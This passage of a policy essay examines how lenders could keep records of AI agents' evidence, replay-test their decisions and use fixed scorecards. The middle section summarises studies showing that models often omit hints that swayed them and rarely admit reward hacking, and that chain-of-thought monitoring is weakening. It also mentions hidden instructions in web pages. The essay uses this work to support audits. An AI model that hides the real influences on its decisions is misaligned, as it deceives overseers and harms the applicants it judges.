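The most obvious objection to a closed record is that it would take too much time and money for ordinary loans. The Ohio commission's company-wide investigation ran from 1924 to 1934, which may be acceptable for a telephone company but not for a car loan. Article 14 has already led to a dispute about cost. The company Bisnode had collected data on about six million people from public registers. It contacted the roughly 90,000 whose email addresses it had, and put a notice on its website for the rest because it estimated that writing to them would cost millions of euros. In 2019 Poland's data protection authority fined Bisnode roughly €220,000. A court later set aside the fine and part of the decision, but upheld the duty to inform people who were still in business.

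About 12,000 people, or 13% of those Bisnode emailed, objected to its use of their data. This suggests that a fair number of people respond when they learn about a file, though most don't. A lender already has its applicants' contact details, so it could send them the record almost for free and would mainly pay for handling replies. If a lender planned to refuse 100,000 people a year, 15% of them replied, and each reply took an employee 20 minutes, the work would take 5,000 hours a year, or about three full-time employees. The figures in this lender example are invented, and difficult disputes would take much longer, but the cost doesn't look prohibitive for a lender of that size.

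Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts have decided how much procedure is due by weighing the person's interest, the likely reduction in errors and the burden on the government. Citron also argues that this test understates the benefit of more procedure when software makes the decisions, because finding a fault in one case can also correct thousands of others. An agent that confuses people with the same name will keep doing it until somebody complains and the lender traces the cause.

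Companies also object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. This is a stronger argument against publishing a model than against showing someone the evidence about herself. A court listing or a landlord's complaint isn't the lender's secret, and the applicant can dispute it without knowing how the agent weighed it. The record does reveal something about where the agent looks, which could help a fraudster avoid leaving traces there. A former landlord may also speak less freely if the tenant will see his name, which is presumably why the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets investigators withhold it. A lender could reasonably leave out a few items on these grounds if a regulator could inspect them, but it then shouldn't base a refusal mainly on something the applicant can't see.

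Delay is a more serious problem. When disclosure arrives with the decision, as in *Ohio Bell*, the person has to persuade someone who has already decided. A job applicant who corrects her file after the employer has hired somebody else is too late for that job. The solution is to disclose a tentative decision first, as the Ohio commission had done with the 1925 valuation. It published a tentative figure of $104.3 million in 1931, heard protests from both the company and the public authorities, and settled on $96.4 million. For a car loan, a week or so to respond might be enough. But the loan applicant needs the car to get to work, so even a week's wait would be a burden, and lenders that decide in minutes would win customers from those that don't. A lender could reduce both problems by approving strong applications immediately and pausing only before a refusal.

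The remaining objection is that a human investigator can testify under oath. The trial in *Millstone* revealed how little time the investigator had spent and how heavily he had relied on one neighbour, neither of which was obvious from his report. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), an engineer lost his security clearance, and with it his job, because of statements by informants he could not question. The Supreme Court held that the government couldn't do this without explicit authorisation from Congress or the President. Questioning can expose a grudge or a guess, and a witness who lies risks prison. An agent can answer questions about its search, but it faces no penalty for being wrong.

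The law gives people less access to human investigators than this contrast suggests. The Fair Credit Reporting Act doesn't let anyone question an investigator or a neighbour before the decision, and most people never sue afterwards. When *Morgan* returned to the Supreme Court in 1941, the justices held that the Secretary of Agriculture should never have had to testify about how he reached his decision. Officials have to justify their decisions from the record, and courts don't ordinarily examine their thoughts. Someone using an AI agent could meet that standard fairly well.

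The loss is greater for evidence gathering, where a lawyer would want to ask why the investigator followed up the eviction and ignored the bakery. A lender could require a named employee to testify about the agent's instructions and why she accepted its record. But she didn't choose to pursue the eviction, and she may not know why the agent did.

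## Keeping a record of the evidence and testing the stated reasons

A lender can test an AI agent's stated reasons by removing one piece of evidence and having the agent decide again, which no court can do with a witness. This works only if the lender has kept the evidence, the instructions and access to the same model. A good record is probably also the easiest substitute for a list of inputs fixed in advance, since the agent produces most of the material anyway and the lender only has to save it.

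### What the record has to contain

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, start from English administrative law, under which courts mostly review how an official reached a decision rather than whether it was right. They want organisations to keep records at every stage, from buying a system to investigating complaints about it. For the stage when the system decides cases, they recommend recording its inputs, outputs and version, the times, any exceptional events, and what the staff using it saw. They insist on recording what actually happened because daily practice often departs from written procedure.

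An agent needs a fuller record, because it follows a different procedure in every case. For each use of a tool, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of evidence tracing, would record which tool the agent chose, what it entered, where it got what it entered, what came back, and how the result affected later steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds the plans that an agent rejected. For our car-loan applicant, the record would look roughly like this:

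| What the lender keeps | What a reviewer could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Every search, in order, with all the results, including those the agent didn't open | The agent never searched for the bakery's sale |
| A copy of each page as the agent received it, with its address and the time | The evicted woman has a different middle initial |
| Pages and notes that the agent dropped | An early note mentioned the initial, but the final report left it out |
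| Every other tool call, with what the agent entered and what came back | The agent requested the credit file with the right date of birth |
| Model version, settings, instructions and available tools | Nobody had told the agent to look into evictions |
| The recommendation and reasons, and anything other software added | The refusal came from the model and wasn't a default |
| What the loan officer saw and changed | She saw a one-page summary without the court listing |

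A web address can't replace a saved copy, because pages change. If the court corrects its listing in March, a reviewer who follows the link in April will find nothing about an eviction and may conclude that the agent invented it.

The lender may also be tempted to tidy the record once a dispute begins. The usual protection is to give each entry a fingerprint, a short code that a program calculates from the entry and from the fingerprint before it:

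$$h_i = H(e_i,\, h_{i-1})$$

Here $e_i$ is entry number $i$, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous fingerprint, and $H$ is a function whose output changes unpredictably when its input changes. If an employee deletes the note about the middle initial, none of the later fingerprints will match. The lender could hide the deletion by recalculating them all, so it has to deposit the latest one with an outsider, perhaps once a day. *Operational Identity* (2026) describes a 2026 proposal by Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian for a tamper-evident ledger that links technical records to a company's governance records. Fingerprints can show that nobody changed the record after it was saved, but not that the software saved everything.

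Even a complete log can be hard to use if it only lists events in order. Suppose entry 9 is the court listing and entry 31 is the search that turned up the landlord's complaint. The agent took its search terms from the listing, so if the listing is about another woman, the complaint probably is too, but a reviewer has to work out that connection. *AgentTrails* (2026) reconstructs such links automatically from logs of tool calls, but acknowledges that no benchmark with known answers exists for judging the reconstructions. *LEDGER* (2026) arranges records by claim, so that a reviewer can start from "unstable housing" and trace it back to a page.

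### Evidence that was available and evidence that mattered

This record would show that the agent had the court listing when it recommended refusal, but not that the listing was the reason for the recommendation.

A record of the available information is enough to check compliance with some rules. English administrative law, for example, requires officials to consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. Cobbe and colleagues point out that a reviewer can check much of this without understanding how a model works. Similarly, if a law barred lenders from letting an agent read anything about an applicant's religion, a church newsletter in the record would prove a breach.

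US credit law mostly requires more than a record of the information a lender had, because it also regulates how the lender uses that information. A reviewer who finds the church newsletter among the saved pages still has to find out whether it affected the decision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* would have developers log "the influence of retrieved information on decisions". Software can save a web page, but it can't record the page's influence directly. Someone has to infer that from what the agent wrote or from how it behaves when the evidence changes.

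### Why the agent's own reasoning is weak proof

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A lender can save this text. In our applicant's case, it might resemble a careful loan officer's notes, with a paragraph on the eviction and another on the bakery. But a model can produce such notes without having based its decision on the reasons in them.

Anthropic tested how often this happens in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers gave a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint that favoured one answer. They used six kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion, the model's own supposed earlier answer, and an answer key obtained without permission. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned that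 influence. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the study and repeats its basic design.

According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so a lender can't assume that detailed notes are honest. Models in the study that had learned during training to exploit hints for a reward acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

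Young then tested 12 models that anyone can download and run. They acknowledged the hint in about 70% of the 10,276 cases where it had changed the answer. The rate ranged from 40% to 90% across models, and larger models didn't reliably acknowledge the hint more often. The models mentioned the supposed earlier answer least often (36%), followed by the expert's opinion (54%). These two hints are the most like what an agent might find in a loan file, such as a note that another lender has already refused the applicant.

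Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer that a user would see. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 88% of the models' reasoning texts but only 29% of their answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 93% of the reasoning texts and none of the answers. A lender that writes its notices from an agent's final report and deletes the reasoning would therefore lose the text more likely to disclose what influenced the decision.

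Models also misreport their reasoning outside artificial tests with planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions, though less of it in models trained to reason at length. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions, with a different argument for each. A lending agent, for example, might agree that our applicant is a worse risk than her neighbour, then agree that the neighbour is the worse risk.

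An agent's conclusion may also contradict its own sound reasoning. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had agents play simulated poker, where a program can calculate the correct answer for each decision. Some agents stated a rule, estimated the numbers correctly and then drew a conclusion that broke the rule. When Claude Haiku did this, it erred on the cautious side 99.5% of the time. Telling an agent to apply its rule mechanically cut such errors from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. Poker is very different from lending, but a lending agent with the same tendency would sometimes refuse people who met the standard it had just written down.

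Newer models may make the written reasoning less useful. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two indirect measures: how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning, and how well they can control what their reasoning contains. Better basic training and some design changes improve models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase their control over what they write. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. The forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence that models which predict text better can also do more without writing out their reasoning.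 *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), found in pre-release tests of new models that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

The reasoning can still help a reviewer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring it can catch far more misbehaviour than monitoring actions and outputs alone. A note about our applicant's religion would be strong evidence against the lender, though the absence of one would be only weak evidence in the lender's favour.

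### The replay test

A replay test counts how often the decision changes when one piece of evidence is changed. Suppose the lender lets our applicant reply to the evidence but still refuses her. The record now has 15 sources: her form, the credit file, 12 web pages and her reply. The lender gives all 15 to the original model with the original instructions, runs it 20 times, and gets 18 refusals. The lender then removes the court listing, runs the model another 20 times, and gets 7 refusals.

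The refusal rate falls from 0.90 to 0.35, a difference of 0.55. Since an agent's answers vary by chance, the lender also needs the standard error, which measures how much this difference would typically vary if someone repeated the whole test:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{20} + \frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{20}} \approx 0.13$$

The true difference is probably between about 0.30 and 0.80. The court listing clearly mattered, but 20 runs give only a rough estimate of its effect.

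The test measures the listing's average effect, not its effect on the day the lender refused her. The agent refuses her 90% of the time with the listing and 35% of the time without it. If we assume that the listing never makes the agent more likely to approve, then about 61% of the refusals (0.55/0.90) depend on it, and the other 39% would have happened anyway. Nobody can tell which kind hers was. The lender could still reasonably name the eviction in her notice, but an honest lender might also tell her that she could well have been refused without the listing.

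Testing all 15 sources in the same way takes 300 reruns in addition to the 20 baseline runs. At an invented price of 10 cents a run, testing one refusal would cost $32. This seems reasonable when someone disputes an $18,000 loan, but a lender that refused 100,000 people a year would spend $3.2 million to test every refusal. It would more likely test disputed refusals and a random sample of the rest. It could also test only the sources that the notice relies on, though it would miss any influence the agent hadn't mentioned.

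Smaller effects take more runs to detect. If removing a page lowers the refusal rate only from 0.90 to 0.80, the lender needs 100 runs with the page and 100 without it to bring the standard error down to 0.05, which is still half the size of the effect. With 15 sources, the lender also has to allow for false alarms. If none of the sources mattered and each test had a 5% chance of wrongly suggesting otherwise, there could be roughly an even chance of at least one false alarm. The usual correction is to require stronger evidence from each test, and the court listing would easily meet that stricter standard.

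*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reports a large test of this kind on a small model that forecasts news events from several articles per question. The researchers removed one article at a time, 1,303 times in all, and also reran the unaltered prompts to measure how much the forecasts varied without any change. Removing an article shifted the forecast by more than 5 percentage points in 460 cases. In 107 of these (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it did between ordinary reruns. With only three runs per prompt, some of the 460 shifts may be chance, so the true share could be lower. The result still supports testing the evidence itself as well as reading the agent's notes.

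The same researchers also planted a false article for each of 489 questions. The model accepted the article's claim and cited it for 81% of the questions, and relied on it without mentioning it for only 2.5%. An agent like this would probably accept a false complaint posted by our applicant's former partner, but it would also probably name the complaint as a reason, so the applicant could dispute it. In another experiment, a larger model had to answer without reasoning first. For 67% of the questions, it gave the answer it most often reached after reasoning, so much of its usual written reasoning may have justified an answer it had already chosen.

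Removing a source can show that it affected the agent's decision without showing that the agent used it for the stated reason. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes the same point about medical models. The court listing contains an address as well as an eviction, and the agent might be reacting to the neighbourhood. The lender could check this by keeping the listing but changing the outcome to "case dismissed". If the agent still refused her 18 times out of 20, the eviction wasn't the reason for the refusals.

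Changing a fact is often better than removing a whole source. Nearly any agent would refuse nearly anyone without a credit file, so removing the file wouldn't show whether the stranger's missed payment affected the decision, but changing that entry from "missed" to "paid" would. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes a method in which the tester finds the factor presented as decisive in the model's reasoning, changes it, and checks whether the decision changes as the reasoning implied. Removing her reply would also be informative, because if the refusal rate stayed the same, the agent either ignored what she wrote or didn't believe it.

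### What a replay test can miss

Suppose the landlord's complaint is as convincing to the agent as the court listing, so that either one is enough for a refusal.

| Evidence about an eviction | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Court listing and landlord's complaint | 18 |
| Complaint only | 18 |
| Court listing only | 18 |
| Neither | 7 |

Both sources report the alleged eviction, so removing either one doesn't change the refusal. A test that removes one source at a time would find that neither mattered, even though the alleged eviction is the main reason for the refusal. This problem will be common, because websites copy each other and an agent that finds something alarming tends to look for confirmation.

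*Cited but Unused* (2026) tested methods for telling whether a model's claims came from the sources it was given. The simplest method removes a source and measures how much less likely the model becomes to make the claim. Its AUC was between 0.54 and 0.67 for six models, not far above chance (0.5), partly because a model can often get the same fact from another source or from memory. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) also describes redundant material as a basic weakness of such methods. These tests concern single claims, though, and removing an input may change a lending decision more easily than a claim about a well-known fact.

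Shapley values divide a joint effect among sources by averaging over combinations of them. They would give the court listing and the complaint 0.275 each, half of the total effect. But 15 sources have 32,768 combinations, so testing each combination 20 times would take more than 650,000 runs. Sampling the combinations reduces the number of runs, but the results may not be reliable. *Cited but Unused* tried a tool that samples 64 random combinations per claim, and the tool did no better than chance on the one model tested. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which uses Shapley values for retrieved documents, acknowledges that a step in its calculation unrealistically treats the documents as independent.

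Removing the fact everywhere it appears would usually be simpler. A reviewer can delete all the pages that mention an eviction together, which takes only 20 more runs. This requires someone to recognise that the pages contain the same claim, and it doesn't help when the agent relies on many weak clues. If hundreds of details in her file each hint slightly at her religion, deleting even ten of them may not change the result.

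Removing evidence in a replay test also can't reveal what the agent never found. The story about the bakery's new owner isn't in the original record. The lender could add it and rerun the decision, but only if somebody knew about the story, and that would normally be the applicant.

The agent found the landlord's complaint only because the court listing had led it to search for an eviction. If the lender deletes the listing from the finished record, the complaint stays, and the test measures only how the agent weighs the evidence it has already gathered. To measure the listing's full effect, the lender would have to remove it at the start and let the agent search again. But the agent might then open pages that nobody saved, and the web will have changed since the first search. A replay test therefore works much better for the final decision than for the search before it.

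Finally, the lender needs the original model, because a replay on its successor would show how a different system treats the applicant's file. An applicant can sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for up to five years, and suppliers often retire a commercial model sooner than that. A model may also change while it is still in service. Young got a rate of 75% for DeepSeek-R1, where Anthropic had got 39%. The hints and scoring method differed, but Young suspects that the company serving the model may also have updated it. Lenders could avoid these problems by using a model they can store themselves, or by having the supplier agree to keep the old version available.

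Suppliers also limit what a lender can test. Sarfati and colleagues trained a small program to read their model's internal activity, and it predicted which way a forecast would shift in 84% of cases, including many where the written reasoning hadn't changed. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* notes that companies selling access to a model over the internet typically don't expose such signals. Most lenders can therefore test a model only by changing the evidence and counting the resulting decisions.

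### Using other models as checkers

No lender could afford to have people read every page behind every refusal, so lenders will want another model to do some of the checking. Checking by a model works best when the task is narrow. *Loyal Agents* (2026) includes instructions for a model that checks whether each stated reason follows from the evidence cited for it. The checker grades each reason on a scale from fully supported to contradicted, and does not assess whether the decision was good. It must also never follow instructions in the text it is checking, because a web page written to fool one model could fool another.

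A checker that sees only the cited evidence would miss the main mistake in our applicant's case. The court listing does report the eviction of a woman with her name, so the reason "previous eviction" would pass. The checker also needs her application form to notice that the middle initial doesn't match. Even then, it would only establish that the evidence supports the reason. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* points out that a model can be complete and correct even when its stated reasoning didn't cause its answer.

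Models are less dependable at judging whether reasoning admits an influence. Young scored the same 10,276 cases with two automated methods, Claude Sonnet 4 alone and a keyword search combined with a panel of three models. They put the overall rate of acknowledgement at 70% and 83%. When the influence was a hint citing an expert's opinion, the rates were 54% and 97%. Agreement between the methods was as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The choice of method also changed how the models ranked, with Qwen3.5-27B first by one and seventh by the other. No people labelled the cases, so nobody knows which method was more accurate.

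The disagreement is partly about what to count. A keyword search counts any mention of the expert, while under the other instructions a case counts only if the reasoning depends on the expert's opinion. To get comparable results from different lenders, a regulator would need to define what counts and have people label a sample of cases.

Even a good checker creates a lot of work. Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 of every 1,000 refusals give an unsupported reason, and the checker catches 90% of these but also flags 10% of the sound refusals. It would flag 45 unsupported refusals and 95 sound ones, so about two thirds of the flags would be false alarms, and it would miss 5 unsupported refusals.

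Running several models, or one model several times, is a limited check. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) warns that agreement among runs can hide an unsupported belief they all share. Asking the agent to check its own work also helps little. According to *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), asking a model whether its explanation sounds plausible doesn't make the explanation more faithful. In that paper's method, an agent instead breaks an explanation into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones in ways that could prove them wrong.

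Some evidence suggests that such tests work in finance. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) used language models to sort alerts about possible money laundering. Its full method, which adds counterfactual checks to retrieved evidence, raised a score for how faithfully explanations responded to the removal of evidence from 0.57 to 0.76. The system's score for naming a change that would have reversed its decision also rose, from 0.41 to 0.58. Even with these improvements, a lender that relied on the system for its notices would still get many of them wrong.

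### How far this meets the five tests

Records and replay tests make up for some of what a lender loses when an agent gathers its own evidence, although the fifth premise of the case for specified inputs is that nothing can make up for this loss.

Saved copies help most with *correction of errors*, because the applicant can use them to point to the middle initial. But she can do this only if she receives the record, and she has no right to it merely because it was kept.

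For *true reasons*, a replay test provides better evidence than the agent's own account, and it can expose a stated reason that made no difference. But it can also wrongly suggest that a reason made no difference when another source supports the same conclusion, and it doesn't restore the common scale for comparing applicants. A lender that tests its main stated reasons and groups the pages that repeat each other could write a more truthful notice than one that copies the agent's report, though it still couldn't guarantee that the notice was complete.

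*Exclusion of forbidden grounds* improves when the suspect fact is easy to isolate. An examiner could remove the church newsletter, or change the applicant's first name from a woman's to a man's, and rerun the decision. An examiner could not test a human loan officer this directly. The test would not detect a trait that the agent infers from many small clues, and neither would a list of inputs.

*Review before use* improves least. Before the lender adopts the agent, a validator can run replay tests on old applications and may find, for example, that the agent gives too much weight to anonymous complaints. The validator can't review the evidence about a new applicant, because it doesn't exist yet. The lender could meet the relaxed version of *review before use* that tribunals satisfy by testing each refusal before sending it, but it would have to pay for the reruns and show the applicant the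 evidence.

The record also makes it easier to find a responsible person, because it can show who wrote the instructions, which model the supplier provided and what the loan officer saw. Someone still has to decide which of them should answer for the refusal, and a long record with many contributors could help each of them blame the others.

### The privacy cost of keeping everything

If an agent reads 12 web pages about each of the 100,000 applicants a lender refuses in a year, the lender will have 1.2 million saved pages by the end of it. The lender would also need records of its approvals, because an auditor can't tell whether the agent treated two people alike without seeing both files. Many of the pages will be about other people. Our applicant's file contains a record of the eviction of another woman, who has never dealt with the lender and doesn't know it has a file that mentions her.

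Cobbe and colleagues warn that such records could be very revealing if they leaked, and could attract the interest of the police and surveillance agencies. Too much information can also make a decision harder to review, because the important page is hard to find among thousands of others. They recommend keeping what is relevant and proportionate for the people who will need it, restricting access, encrypting the records, and logging who looks at them.

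That advice is hard to apply to an agent because nobody knows in advance which page will matter. Deleting the church newsletter would protect the applicant's privacy but destroy the proof that the agent had read it. The lender could then claim that it never knew her religion.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the evidence but restrict its use. The lender could seal the full record when it makes a decision, open it only for a dispute, an audit or a court order, and delete it once the deadline for claims has passed. For the approvals, it could keep full records of a random sample and only the searches and reasons for the rest. It should also prevent its agents from searching the sealed records. Otherwise, the next time either woman applied for a loan, an agent could find the eviction in the lender's own files, even if the court had removed the listing years earlier.

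## Letting agents gather evidence but limiting what decides

A lender can avoid part of the privacy problem by limiting what the agent may read before it starts, because there are then fewer pages to store. Restrictions also restore some of the human specification that a free search gives up. The lender can limit where the agent looks, or let it gather documents freely but have a fixed model decide from a few approved fields. It can also let the agent propose new inputs, which affect no applicant's decision until people approve them. Using a fixed model helps most with the five tests, although the agent still has much of its discretion when it fills in the fields.

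### Limiting sources and tools

Suppose the lender lets its agent use only the credit bureau, the state courts' official records and twelve months of the applicant's bank statements. The lender bars social networks, review sites and news sites. It also gives the agent read-only access, so the agent can't change a record, submit a form or email the applicant's employer.

Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, recommend similar limits. Their Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, from Singapore's government technology agency and a Singaporean university, matches an agent's abilities to risks and the risks to controls. It grades each control as compulsory, standard or best practice. For an agent like the lender's, the relevant ones include:

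- using structured search services instead of scraping web pages (compulsory);
- favouring results from verified, high-quality sites (standard);
- granting only the minimum permissions, and no power to change data unless strictly necessary (standard);
- withholding personal or sensitive data unless the task strictly requires it (best practice).

Khoo and colleagues apply the framework to an imaginary research agent that searches the web and writes reports. They find 38 risks that could apply, and judge 10 of them likely and serious enough to need controls, including unreliable websites and pages with hidden instructions. Some of the low ratings assume that a person will check the report, so a lender that acted on it automatically would have to rate those risks higher. The framework is a sensible checklist, but they acknowledge that it has not yet been evaluated empirically, so nobody knows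 how much it would reduce mistakes in lending.

For our car-loan applicant, the source limits exclude the landlord's complaint. If 3 of the 12 pages remain, and each still has the hypothetical 3% chance of a wrong adverse match, her risk of at least one such match falls from 31% to 9%. She can also dispute an entry in a credit file more easily than a post on a review site.

The eviction stays, however, because the court's records are an approved source and the listing in them is genuine. The agent still has to decide whether the evicted woman is our applicant and which facts to draw from each source. It might count overdrafts against one person and payments to a betting company against another, even though each person's statements show both. Read-only access doesn't help with this, since it limits only what the agent can change.

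A lender can further limit what the agent sees from a source by changing the tool. A tool could return only the applicant's total pay for each month instead of her bank statements, so the agent would never see a donation to her church. Somebody has to define "pay" before building such a tool, so a tool this narrow provides a human-specified input.

Two principles of the EU's GDPR push lenders in this direction. Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and not to use it later in ways incompatible with them. This suits source limits fairly well, because a lender can check in advance what each database is for. Data minimisation requires the data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary. This is harder to apply to an agent, which may have to read a year of statements to find out whether anything in them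 matters. A lender could argue that the reading was necessary, but a regulator could reply that a tool returning twelve monthly totals would have been enough.

An approved source may also need an expiry date. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, couldn't keep records of people being released from their remaining debts after insolvency for longer than the public register did. SCHUFA had kept them for three years, while the register kept them for six months. An agent with access to an old copy of a register could easily cause the same problem.

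Source limits restore part of *review before use*, since a validator can assess a database once for all applicants. They help with *exclusion of forbidden grounds* only where a whole source is the problem, as with social networks. They do very little for *true reasons*, because the lender still has no common set of facts on which to compare applicants. They also reduce flexibility. If the lender bars news sites, it excludes the story that the bakery may close, but also the later story about its new owner, which could have helped the applicant get her loan.

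### A fixed model that decides from approved fields

In a two-stage design, the agent reads whatever is available from its sources, then fills in a short form without making a recommendation. A scorecard that people have tested determines the decision from the form alone.

Suppose the lender has corrected the stranger's missed payment. Our applicant now has 235 points for payment history, 120 for her debt-to-income ratio and 110 for length of credit history, for a total of 465. The lender has also replaced the factor for time at her address with a field called "stable income", worth 60 points for yes and 10 for no. The passing score is still 505, so the decision now depends on that field.

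Her pay averages $3,000 a month, and her lowest month was $2,400, or 80% of the average. What the agent enters depends on how the lender defined the field.

| Definition of "stable income" | What the agent found | Entry | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Does she have a stable income?" | The bakery may close | No | 475 | Refused |
| "Does she have a stable income?" | The bakery has a new owner who kept the staff | Yes | 525 | Approved |
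| Same employer for 12 months, lowest month at least 70% of average | Her bank statements | Yes | 525 | Approved |
| Same employer for 12 months, lowest month at least 85% of average | Her bank statements | No | 475 | Refused |

With the loose definition, the agent's choice of search determines the outcome, just as it did when the agent made the recommendation itself. The scorecard is perfectly consistent, but it only adds a calculation. With either of the precise definitions, the result depends on a threshold that a person chose for all applicants, and a validator can check how well that threshold predicts repayment.

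Under a precise definition, neither story about the bakery counts any more, but the agent still has some discretion. If customers' tips reach her through a payment app, the agent has to decide whether they are pay. The definition can also be unfair, since someone with two steady part-time jobs might fail it after changing one of them.

Small error rates add up here too. If an agent fills in each of ten fields correctly 97% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole form right for only 74% of applicants. Many of the errors won't change the result, because one wrong field matters only for people near the passing score, but our applicant is one of them.

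The lender can measure how much discretion a definition leaves by having two employees and the agent fill in the same field for, say, 300 past applications. If the employees often disagree, the definition is too loose. If they agree with each other but not with the agent, the agent is misreading something. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) warns that such tests estimate reliability only for inputs like those tested, so the sample should include applicants with tips, seasonal work or several employers.

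### Concept bottleneck models

Machine-learning researchers have studied the two-stage design for years, mostly with images. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, used it to grade arthritis in knee X-rays. One part of their model looks at the image and predicts ten findings that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. Another part predicts the grade from those findings alone. In symbols,

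$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

where $x$ is the image, $\hat{c}$ the predicted findings (the "concepts") and $\hat{y}$ the predicted grade. In the loan example, $x$ is everything the agent reads, $g$ is the agent, $\hat{c}$ is the completed form and $f$ is the scorecard.

The restriction did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays. When the researchers trained the two parts separately, which is closest to the lender's arrangement, the typical error was 0.435 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary model that went straight from image to grade. The restriction did reduce accuracy in a second task, identifying 200 species of bird from 112 attributes such as wing colour. The separately trained model got 24% of the birds wrong, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary model. But when the researchers pasted the birds onto unfamiliar backgrounds, the separately trained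 model got 48% wrong and the ordinary model 63%, because the ordinary model had relied more on the scenery.

Koh and colleagues replaced some of the predicted findings with a radiologist's reading and had the second part recalculate the grade. Correcting two of the ten findings cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. If our applicant proved that her income is stable, she would get the same kind of recalculation without the lender having to run the agent again.

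### How extra information leaks through the fields

A correction like this only makes sense if the field contains what its name suggests. A human asked whether a blue-breasted bird has a grey breast would enter 0. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model that can enter any number between 0 and 1 might enter 0.2, and the second part can learn to use the 0.2 as a hint about the species. This is called leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model whose concept "young" also encoded the name of a basketball team, which helped the model predict that the person in a picture was male.

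In lending, a system could enter 0.62 for stable income if an applicant lives in one neighbourhood and 0.64 if she lives in another. The deciding model could learn to use the second decimal place to distinguish the neighbourhoods, while the notice would truthfully list "stable income" as the reason.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage by comparing the model's entries with the true values. For concept $i$, their main score is

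$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here $c_i$ is the true value, $\hat{c}_i$ is the model's entry and $y$ is the outcome. $I$ is the mutual information, or how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other, and $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the outcome. A field with no leakage scores 0.

Suppose a lender tests a sample in which half the borrowers defaulted, so $H(y)$ is 1 bit. Half the borrowers had stable incomes, and 40% of these defaulted, compared with 60% of the rest. The true value therefore provides about 0.03 bits of information about default. The agent entered "yes" for stable income for half the borrowers, but only 30% of these defaulted, compared with 70% of those with a "no". Its entries provide about 0.12 bits, so the leakage score is 0.09. The agent's entries predict default better than the true values do,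 so the agent has put information other than income stability into the field.

Ordinary accuracy checks can miss this leakage completely. Parisini and colleagues compared two models that both identified every concept and every outcome correctly in pictures of simple shapes. When they replaced the models' concept values with the true ones, one model stayed just as accurate, but the other's accuracy fell by 67 percentage points. A lender can run the same check by having people fill in the fields for a sample of past borrowers. If the predictions get worse with correct entries, the fields have been carrying hidden information. Passing the check doesn't rule out leakage, though.

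They also found that leakage tends to increase when the list of concepts leaves out something important. In one example, a model recommends cancer treatment using only features of a local biopsy, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. During training, such a model can encode signs of spread in a concept like tumour grade, and a doctor who corrected the grade would then change the recommendation for the wrong reason. When they removed a large share of the concepts from five datasets, leakage rose in 14 of the 15 kinds of model they compared. The best accuracy possible from the true concepts fell from nearly 100% to between 66% and 84%. A lender with a short list therefore has to accept less accurate predictions, or it will be tempted by a system that recovers the accuracy through leakage.

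*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats leakage more favourably, partly because forcing a model to rely only on its concepts can make it much less accurate. Accepting leakage may be reasonable when someone only wants good predictions, but it is bad for a refused applicant, who can't dispute information that doesn't appear on the form.

The simplest protection is to allow only yes or no in each field and to train the two parts separately. Parisini and colleagues regard such models as free of leakage by construction. Using only a few yes/no fields also leaves little room for hidden information. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) likewise reduces leakage by using fewer concepts for each prediction.

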